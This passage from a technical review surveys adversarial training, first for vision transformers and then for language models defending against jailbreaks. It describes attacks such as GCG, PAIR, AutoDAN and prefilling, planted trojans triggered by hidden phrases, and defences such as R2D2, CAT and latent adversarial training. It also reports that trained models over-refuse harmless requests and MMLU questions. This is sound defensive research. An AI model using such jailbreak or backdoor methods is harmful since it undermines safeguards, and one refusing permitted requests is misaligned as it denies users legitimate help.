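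*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) leaves out some of the heavy augmentation, increases the attack budget gradually at the start of training and uses stronger weight decay. Like the other team's method, it makes the task easier early on, but through the attack rather than the augmentation.

A standard ViT starts by embedding each image patch separately. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this step with a convolutional stem, a few layers of small filters that overlap across patch borders. They made the same change to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several features from Transformers, including GELU and a first step that cuts the image into patches. With adversarial training on ImageNet, the new stem made both ViTs and ConvNeXts more robust.

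The stem helped most against attacks that the networks hadn't trained on. Singh and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks and also tested against L2 and L1 attacks. The L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues compare two medium-sized ConvNeXts, one with the new stem and one that Liu and colleagues trained in the usual way in 2023. The network with the new stem had higher robust accuracy: 56.3% versus 55.8% under L∞, 49.4% versus 44.7% under L2, and 23.6% versus 21.2% under L1. The two teams' training also differed in other ways, including whether it started from pretrained weights, so the stem may not account for the whole improvement.

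The benefit seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that convolutional layers make a ViT easier to fool, but their hybrids had only ordinary training and contained much more convolution than a short stem. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any texture that predicts the label, while adversarial training discourages it from using texture that an attacker can easily change. Adversarial training may therefore keep the benefit of overlapping filters with less of the weakness.

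Liu and colleagues trained newer designs on the same number of images with the same number of attack steps, so their results can be compared closely. Swin, a Transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, reached 56.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at medium size and 59.6% at large size. ConvNeXts with almost the same number of parameters reached 55.8% and 58.5%. These gaps are much smaller than the nine points that Bai and colleagues gained by changing the ResNet's activation function.

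### Larger models and web images

By 2023, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers had about 200 million parameters. Wang and colleagues developed AdvXL in 2024 to train a ViT with one billion parameters on more than a billion web images. Full adversarial training at that scale would have taken about 20 times as much compute, so they split training into a long, light stage and a short, intensive one.

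In the first stage, the network trains on small images with weak attacks. A 112×112 image gives a ViT 49 patches instead of the usual 196, which cuts the computation to about a quarter. The attack takes one PGD step, or two for the largest models. In the second stage, the network trains on full-sized images with three attack steps. The largest models trained on 5.12 billion small images and then about 45 million larger ones, so the second stage accounted for less than 1% of the images.

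Experiments with a medium-sized ViT on ImageNet show why the second stage is necessary. After the first stage alone, accuracy was 68.5% on unaltered images and 39.3% under 20-step PGD. The second stage, twenty epochs of intensive training, raised these figures to 73.0% and 52.5%. Using full-sized images throughout gave 75.5% and 54.5%, but pre-training took four times the computation. Three attack steps in the first stage were no better than one, but reducing the second-stage attack from three steps to one cut robust accuracy to 50.6%. A network can apparently learn most of what it needs from weak attacks as long as it trains on stronger ones at the end.

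Web images come with captions instead of class labels. To use them, Wang and colleagues took a text encoder from CLIP-style training, which turns a caption into a vector, and kept it fixed. The ViT learned to produce a similar vector for the matching image. For image i, the main part of the loss is

−log [ exp(s·hᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·hᵢ·tⱼ) ]

Here hᵢ is the image's vector, tⱼ is the vector of caption j in the batch, and s is a learned scale. If s is 10 and the batch has two captions, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to the correct caption and 0.3 to the other has a loss of 0.007. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.5 and 0.6, the loss rises to 1.31. Training lowers the loss on the attacked images, so the captions replace the labels used in ordinary adversarial training.

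Wang and colleagues then varied the model, the dataset and the length of training. Every model also trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | Additional dataset | Images seen in first stage | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
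| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet-1K alone, replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same replacement added 2.2 points. More varied images raised ViT-L's robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1% with the same amount of training. The final increase to 68.2% is harder to explain because the model, dataset and length of training all changed together.

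Scale also changed which architecture did better. With the same two-stage recipe on ImageNet-1K, a ConvNeXt of about the same size beat ViT-B in robust accuracy, 54.2% to 52.5%. On LAION-400M, ViT-L beat the large ConvNeXt, 62.2% to 58.5%. But ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and the ConvNeXt has 198 million, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention.

The largest AdvXL model, ViT-g/14, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best model in the comparison, the large Swin, reached 59.6%. ViT-g needed about 12 times as much computation as the Swin.

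AdvXL's ViT-g was trained only against L∞ attacks, but it also reached 70.4% accuracy under L2 attacks and 46.7% under L1. The best earlier figures were 56.2% and 33.8%, for a ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem that Singh and colleagues tested on 320×320 images. At 224×224, the same ConvNeXt scored 47.0% and 22.2%. L1 and L2 budgets limit the total change to an image, and a 320×320 image has about twice as many pixels, so some of the apparent robustness may come from spreading a fixed budget over more pixels. ViT-g finished training on 336×336 images, so the ConvNeXt's scores at 320×320 are the fairer comparison.

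Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack using generated images. During training, the loss swung up and down and the network then overfit to adversarial images, which they reduced by changing the training strategy. Their score is half a point above ViT-g's, a difference of about 27 images on a test set of 5,000, the size RobustBench uses. The two results are better read as a tie, but Wu and Huang's result shows that generated images can support this level of robustness on ImageNet.

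### What a score of 71% means

At 71.54% accuracy under attack, the model still misclassifies 28.46% of test images, some of which it would get wrong without an attack. ViT-g misclassifies 16.1% of unaltered images and 29.0% of attacked ones. In a sample of 5,000 images, these rates would mean 805 errors without an attack and another 645 with one. An attacker would therefore succeed on about 15% of the images that the model had classified correctly.

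A model's accuracy under attack on ImageNet can rise because it classifies unaltered images better or because it loses less accuracy to the attack. The large Swin classified 78.9% of unaltered images correctly and lost 19.3 points under attack. ViT-g did better on both measures, starting five points higher and losing only 12.9.

These scores are also only upper bounds, and they apply only to changes within the 4/255 budget.

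### ViTs and WideResNets on CIFAR

Convolutional networks kept their lead for longer on CIFAR-10, whose original training set has only 50,000 images. The best Transformer in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table is Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-L12, a variant that computes attention between features rather than patches. It ranks 44th with a robust accuracy of 57.58%. The top entry by best known robust accuracy, a convolutional WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, reaches 73.71%. Transformers rank somewhat higher in the CIFAR-100 table, where XCiT-L12 is ninth with 35.08%.

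In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported higher scores for ViTs that neither table lists. They trained with TRADES and the 50 million generated images from Wang, Pang and colleagues' work on diffusion models. Their ViTs cut each 32×32 image into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels, whereas the 16×16 patches common on ImageNet would give only four.

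The generated images made a large difference. Wu and colleagues trained the medium-sized ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of original and generated images and tested it with 40-step PGD:

| Share of generated images | Unaltered images | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
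| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Without generated images, the ViT was clearly behind a WideResNet-70-16, which with no extra data has 85.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 57.1% under AutoAttack, a harder test than PGD. Training on generated images alone raised the ViT's robust accuracy by almost 17 points compared with training on the original images. The researchers took this as a sign that ViTs need a lot of data to avoid overfitting. To keep the process simple, they didn't use early stopping and tested each network at the end of training.

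After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same generated images and 71.07% for a redesigned version of it. The ViT's lead over either is small and depends partly on tuning. Wu and colleagues chose the TRADES weight β = 3 after comparing results on the test images. The ViT scored 70.98% at β = 5, the value that works best for WideResNets. On CIFAR-100, the two designs were nearly equal after 2,000 epochs, at 42.74% for the ViT and 42.67% for the WideResNet.

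The ViT had fewer parameters (85 million versus 267 million) and needed a little over half as much computation per image. It was also more accurate on unaltered images (94.35% versus 93.25%). The evidence that the smaller network was equally robust is stronger than the evidence for a lead of a few tenths of a point.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the result was due to their choice of optimiser, Lion, whose step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. For a smaller WideResNet, switching from SGD to Lion raised robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The ViT depended much more on Lion, and with SGD it reached just 75.06% accuracy on unaltered images.

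Larger models and longer training widened the gap. ViT-B/2 reached 72.52% after 6,000 epochs, and ViT-L/2 reached about 74.9% after 10,000. That is about a point above the 73.71% of WideResNet-94-16, which trained for as many epochs on more and better generated images (300 million). This is the best evidence that ViTs can beat convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, although the two teams' training recipes also differed in other ways. The team that trained the WideResNet predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, which would leave both designs room to improve.

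ViT-L/2 misclassifies about 25% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack but only 4% without one. The attack therefore causes more than four-fifths of its errors under attack, whereas more than half of ViT-g's errors under attack on ImageNet would occur without it. CIFAR-10 has fewer classes and a larger perturbation budget, which probably explains much of this difference.

### When overfitting does no harm

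The CIFAR results raise the question of when a ViT can fit its adversarial training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones. Statisticians call this outcome benign overfitting, in contrast to robust overfitting, where robustness on new images declines. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) derived conditions for benign overfitting in a simplified model.

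In their data, each image consists of M patches, which are vectors with d numbers each. One patch holds the signal, either μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class. The two signals have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles. All other patches contain random noise with standard deviation σ and no information about the class. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

which compares the signal's length with the typical length of a noise patch.

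The network has one self-attention layer, which learns its query, key and value matrices, followed by a fixed linear output. To classify well, it should learn to attend to the signal patch. An attacker can move every patch by up to τ, measured by the L2 norm. What the network learns depends on the size of τ:

- **Small changes, up to about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the queries and keys.** Training proceeds much as it would without an attack. The network learns to attend to the signal, and overfitting is benign if N·SNR² is above some constant, where N is the number of training images.
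- **Larger changes, up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖.** The attack cancels what the attention weights would learn, so every patch keeps a weight of about 1/M and the network behaves like a linear classifier. It can still become robust, but it needs a higher SNR or more images, and training takes M times as many steps.
- **Changes of ‖μ‖ or more.** No classifier can have a robust error below 25%, because the attacker can erase the signal.

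The limit for any classifier is stricter than this last condition implies. The midpoint between two perpendicular signals lies about 0.71‖μ‖ from each. An attacker with that budget can move either signal there, which makes the classes indistinguishable, so any classifier is wrong at least half the time.

When overfitting is benign, Zhang and colleagues prove that the robust test error is at most

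exp( −C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

for some constant C. Without an attack, the last factor is 1. Suppose that C·d·SNR² is 8, so the bound on ordinary test error is e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. If the attacker can change each patch by half the signal's length, the exponent shrinks to a quarter and the bound rises to e⁻², about 13.5%. A network can therefore be nearly perfect on unaltered images and have a much weaker guarantee under attack, even in this simple setting.

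The researchers tested the theory on generated data with 16 patches of 1,024 numbers each. They used between 2 and 22 training examples and trained each network until its loss fell below 0.01. All the networks fitted their training data, but only those with enough examples and a strong enough signal were accurate on new data. As predicted, the boundary between success and failure followed N·SNR², the number of training examples times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so halving that ratio would require about four times as many examples.

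Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, including in experiments with a realistic ViT-Base. They scaled every image to the same length and added random noise to control the signal-to-noise ratio. These changes make the images fit the theory better but resemble the photographs in robustness benchmarks less.

The theory predicts that more training images help, as they do in practice, and it may explain why strong augmentation can do harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding noise to training images increases the number of images but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' failed training run, in which heavy augmentation and attacks together made the images too hard to learn, although the theory doesn't cover distortions such as MixUp.

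But the theory's conditions are far from those of real training. The proof requires the number of values per patch to grow at least with the square of the number of training images. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million images, whose square is over 1.6 trillion, while a 16×16 colour patch has 768 values. Real images also spread information about the class over many patches instead of confining it to one. So the theory shows that benign overfitting is possible with self-attention, but it can't predict how robust a ViT will be on ImageNet.

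## How language models are adversarially trained

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack on the model at almost every step, and attacks on text are slow. Because tokens are discrete, the attack has to run the model on hundreds of candidate strings to see which one helps. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that GCG, which searches for a string to append to a request, takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model using an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, the attacks alone would take 1,333 hours in a training run with 500 steps and eight new attacks per step.

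For images, the inner attack usually raises the loss on the correct label. For language models, a harmful request has many possible harmful answers, so the attack usually tries to make the model give one particular answer. Training then makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. Searching for attack text is slow, so researchers have also paid people to write attacks, reused the results of earlier searches, or changed the vectors inside the model instead of the text.

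### Failures written by people

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, relied mainly on people. In their task, a language model continues a short story excerpt by one sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters blocks any continuation in which a character gets hurt. The classifier fails when it lets an injury through. They first trained it on 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of which contained an injury, and then attacked it in three rounds:

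1. Contractors wrote snippets with injuries that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This round gave 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the injury score. They produced 4,904 examples.

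After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far, keeping the total number of snippets the same. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The estimate of the increase without the tool is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5 times.

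The training did not measurably worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary stories. On 100,033 new snippets, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries. Both blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets because the researchers had set a very strict threshold. This mattered little, since the story model could write another sentence, and raters found the filtered continuations about as good as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be far less useful.

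The failures that contractors found in the final classifier tended to be milder, with injuries that the text only implied. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures with direct injuries, partly because they tried different strategies. The doubled search time therefore applies to these contractors and their strategies, and a 26-minute search is not a serious obstacle for a determined attacker.

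### Searching for text during training

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful requests with a standard way to test attacks on them. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it together with a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them as the model changes, instead of starting each search from nothing. Each of its 500 training steps works as follows:

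1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, to make its harmful answer more likely under the current weights.
3. Update the weights to lower the sum of three losses.

After every 50 training steps, the program resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied. The three losses are:

away loss: −log(1 − p(harmful answer | attacked prompt))

toward loss: −log p(refusal | attacked prompt)

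utility loss: −log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The away loss is 0.69 when the harmful answer has a probability of 50%, but only 0.01 when the probability is 1%, so it contributes little once the harmful answer is unlikely. Training includes the utility loss because a model can keep the other two losses low by refusing everything.

The R2D2 training run took 16 hours on eight A100s. It produced a version of Mistral-7B on which GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

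Adversarial training seemed at first to make models only slightly less useful, but later tests were less favourable. In the earlier evaluation on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable Mistral model scored 6.5.

### Perturbing embeddings

An attacker can only send real tokens, but a developer training the model can change a token's embedding by any amount. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this to bring PGD-style attacks back into training. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), goes as follows:

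1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that".
2. Look up the embedding of every token in the request.
3. Take ten gradient steps that change the embeddings so as to make the harmful answer more likely. The change to each token has an L2 budget, which for Mistral-7B is 5% of the average length of an embedding.
4. Hold the changed embeddings fixed and update the weights.

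If x + δ stands for the request with its changed embeddings, the update lowers

−0.5·log p(refusal | x + δ) + 0.5·log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The first term trains the model to refuse, the second trains it not to comply, and the third keeps it useful. The training data has seven ordinary requests for each harmful one, and the ordinary requests come from a large set of chat conversations.

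Unlike R2D2's away loss, the second term has no minimum. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% still reduces the logarithm by 4.6, so training can keep lowering the probability long after the answer has become unlikely. In early experiments, this term tended to dominate, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs of 0.5 for the refusal loss and −5 for the logarithm in the second term. Below its cut-off, a term has almost no effect on the weights.

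Suppose the model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful answer 30%. The refusal loss is then 1.61 and the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability is −1.20, so both terms still affect the update. If the probabilities are instead 70% and 0.5%, the two values are 0.36 and −5.30. Both are past their cut-offs, so the update depends mainly on the other examples. The researchers also tried R2D2's away loss in their own method, but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

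### A version based on preferences

Xhonneux and colleagues also developed a variant called continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), which needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original model that sees the unaltered request. If p is the trained model and p₀ the original, CAPO computes

h = log[ p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x) ] − log[ p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | x) ]

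and lowers (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The refusal must then gain on the harmful answer by a factor of e², about 7.4, compared with the original model.

For example, suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 50% and the harmful answer 1%. If the attack changes these to 40% and 5%, h is −1.83 and the loss is 14.7. If training brings them to 90% and 0.2% under attack, h is 2.20 and the loss is 0.04. Lowering the harmful answer's probability further would raise the loss, because h would move further from its target. The original model therefore acts as an anchor, which is why Xhonneux and colleagues could leave out the utility data.

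### From embeddings to real text

The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to real tokens, and a typical jailbreak adds or rewrites whole sentences instead of shifting every word slightly. Protection against embedding perturbations may therefore not carry over to jailbreaks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether it does on 40 HarmBench requests. AutoDAN, one of their attacks, evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

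| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
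| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

CAT's protection carries over to GCG and AutoDAN. This is due to the attack used in training, since fine-tuning Gemma with the same loss but no attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, while an attack of one gradient step lowered it by 62.5. PAIR is a harder test, and CAT hardly helped Mistral or Phi-3 against it. PAIR's success rate was 10% on Zephyr trained with CAT and much higher on the R2D2 model, although the paper gives the R2D2 figure as 60% in its results table and 40% in its text.

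Phi-3 can still be broken after CAPO training, despite the zeros. Those results come from 40 requests, and a true success rate of up to about 7% could produce no successes in a sample that small. Another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers, succeeded on 17.5% of the requests.

The harmless requests in the last column, such as "Tell me a story", are phrased as commands, like those in HarmBench. The model had apparently learned from R2D2 training to refuse this style as well as harmful content. It refused to tell a story when commanded to, but agreed when Xhonneux and colleagues asked politely. It also complied with 12.5% of the harmful requests in a politely worded version of the test.

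Standard benchmarks had not revealed this over-refusal because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Without it, a chat model may not behave as it does with users. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions from the general knowledge test MMLU and Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

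CAT also made the models worse at conversation. Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51, below the R2D2 model's 5.74, and Gemma's fell from 5.76 to 4.64. Multiple-choice scores fell much less, so knowledge tests alone would understate how much the training degrades the models.

### Attacking the hidden layers

The inner attack can also change the vectors that one layer of a network passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed this as a defence against failures that no known input triggers. A real attacker can't change these vectors directly, so robustness to such changes isn't the goal in itself.

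Trojans illustrate their reasoning most clearly. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare phrase. An attack on the text would have to find that phrase among an enormous number of possibilities. But the phrase must produce some pattern inside the model that sets off the behaviour, and an attack on the hidden layers may reach that pattern by following the gradient, without knowing the phrase. The model can then learn to behave well even when the pattern is present.

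Many hidden states correspond to no possible input, so training against them could waste effort or do harm. To limit this, Casper and colleagues kept the altered hidden-state values within the range that the current batch produced without an attack.

They tested an untargeted version, in which the attack raises the loss on good examples. For images, they planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 and then trained it further on clean ImageNet pictures. They measured how much each method improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent training gave a 68% greater improvement than pixel-based adversarial training, both on 18 kinds of attack that neither had trained on and on trojans triggered by a patch, but only a 1.5% greater improvement on trojans triggered by natural features. Pixel-based training made most networks more vulnerable to the unseen attacks.

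The language results were much weaker. On Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier task, latent training improved the trade-offs by only about 1% more than training on perturbed embeddings. In text generation with Llama-2-7B, latent training removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on another. In some runs, every method tested, including adding random noise to the hidden layers, made a trojan stronger. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

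Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. It changes the prompt's hidden vectors at four layers, each with its own L2 budget, to make a specific harmful answer more likely. The model then learns to favour the harmless answer under the same changes. They combined this method with attacks on the embeddings and compared it with refusal training on harmful requests without an attack.

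For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (an older gradient-guided search) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

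The true success rates may be even lower, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successful attacks their automated judge reported were false positives. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama-3 experiment didn't test training with embedding attacks alone, so we can't tell from it how much the attacks on hidden layers contributed.

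Tests on planted backdoors, also called trojans, isolate that contribution better. The researchers trained five models with backdoors to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent attacks, and a separate model scored how safe the answers were. For one backdoor, the average score with the trigger present was −10.1 before this training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 after preference training with latent attacks. The training never used the trigger, though it did use general examples of harmful text. These results support the original idea better than the untargeted language experiments do, because a trigger unknown to the defender largely stopped working.

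But latent training doesn't seem to erase knowledge from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues also used it to try to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks. They then retrained the model repeatedly on just two examples of the removed material. On average, this recovered 59.9% of the lost test performance, compared with 74.7% when the knowledge had been removed without latent attacks. The method was also hard to tune, and its results depended on the layers, dataset and perturbation size.

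### What each method costs

Counting passes, in which the model runs once forwards or backwards, gives a rough comparison of the methods.

| Method | What the inner attack changes | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks with a tool | The words of a story | Contractors rewrite it | 13 to 26 minutes of a person's time per failure |
| R2D2 | The text of a harmful request | Five steps of GCG | 2,570 passes per attack |
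| CAT and CAPO | Token embeddings | Ten gradient steps | 20 passes per attack |
| Targeted latent training | Embeddings and four hidden layers | Gradient steps | Nine times the passes of plain refusal training |

Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for a whole R2D2 training run, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. By this count, R2D2 needs about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT. But the count assumes 2,000 training steps with 32 attacks per step, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight attacks per step. With the smaller numbers, R2D2's attacks need about 10.3 million passes, which is 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's.

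The number of passes is also a poor guide to computing time. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their latent method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. That saving is still large enough to affect which methods a small research group can afford.

### Why embedding attacks might protect against text attacks

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) looked for an explanation using the regression task described earlier, where a linear Transformer infers a rule from examples in its prompt. In their version, the model multiplies each example's vector by an embedding matrix, and the training attack changes the embedded vector by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes the examples themselves.

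They solved a simplified form of this training problem exactly. If each example has just one input xᵢ with variance 1, and the prompt is long, their solution reduces to roughly

ŷ = w² / (w² + ε²) · (average of yᵢxᵢ) · x_q

where w is the embedding weight and x_q is the query. Without a training attack, the fraction is 1 and the prediction is correct. With w = 1 and ε = 0.5, the fraction is 0.8. The model now relies less on its examples, so an attacker who changes one of them moves the prediction 20% less. It also answers 8 where the correct answer is 10, which is a simple case of robustness costing accuracy. If training made w much larger, the fraction would return towards 1 and the protection would disappear.

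With more than one input, the result depends on the singular values σᵢ of the embedding matrix, which measure how far it stretches vectors in different directions. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attack. Leaving out constants and the size of the attack at test time, its main part is

Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

A larger ε lowers the upper bound, and so does a matrix that stretches all directions about equally. With ε = 1, the expression is 1 for singular values of 1 and 1, and 4.8 for singular values of 1.5 and 0.5. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, though, and real language models are neither linear nor trained on regression.

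The bound suggested a change to CAT. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on how much the singular values differ from their average:

CAT loss + β·Σ(σᵢ − average σ)²

They tested it on six models with six attacks, using 100 harmful requests and five tries for each. They measured usefulness as the share of answers that another language model preferred to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Each cell gives percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT.

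| Model | Answers preferred | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 77 / 37 / 65 | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 91 / 16 / 29 | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 87 / 68 / 66 | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 / 46 / 30 | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 / 77 / 74 | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 |
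| Gemma-2B | 64 / 42 / 40 | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 |

Mistral became much less useful after CAT, with its share falling from 91% to 16%. Xhonneux and colleagues, however, had found that an earlier version of Mistral still answered every harmless request after CAT. The two teams trained with different settings, but they also measured different things, and a model can respond to every request while giving much worse answers.

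Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Their evidence is strongest for Vicuna, where ER-CAT recovered most of the lost usefulness but gave up a few points of robustness against most attacks. But ER-CAT did not improve both usefulness and resistance to GCG on any of the six models. On Llama-3.1, usefulness fell by another 16 points, while GCG's success rate fell by only one point.

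Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang also lowered the weight of the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on usefulness or robustness. The experiments therefore don't establish that evening out the singular values helps.

### Short attacks and mixed attacks

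The same kind of theory offers a way to speed up text-based training. Fu and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), found that training on adversarial strings of a certain length can protect a model against quadratically longer ones. Doubling the training length would then roughly quadruple the length the model can withstand. Training on short strings could save developers time in every step, because the search has fewer tokens to choose. The result applies to strings added to a request, but not necessarily to attacks that rewrite the request itself.

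MixAT, a 2025 method by Dékány and colleagues, combines text and embedding attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it adds some text attacks to continuous adversarial training and takes about as long to run as CAT. Its training data includes paraphrased requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested published versions of both methods on 40 HarmBench requests. On Zephyr-7B, GCG succeeded 15% of the time after CAT and never after MixAT, and both versions answered 97.5% of harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded more often after MixAT (12.5%) than after CAT (2.5%), though the MixAT version answered slightly more harmless requests (90% versus 85%). Adding text attacks clearly helped on Zephyr-7B, but two base models are too few to show that it helps in general.

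### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the adversarial examples in a batch. If a model handles most of them well, a few dangerous failures have little effect on the average. Zhang and colleagues developed WARDEN to give these examples more weight. It leaves the inner attack unchanged and replaces the average of the losses J with

λr + (λ + κ)·log[ average of exp(J / (λ + κ)) ]

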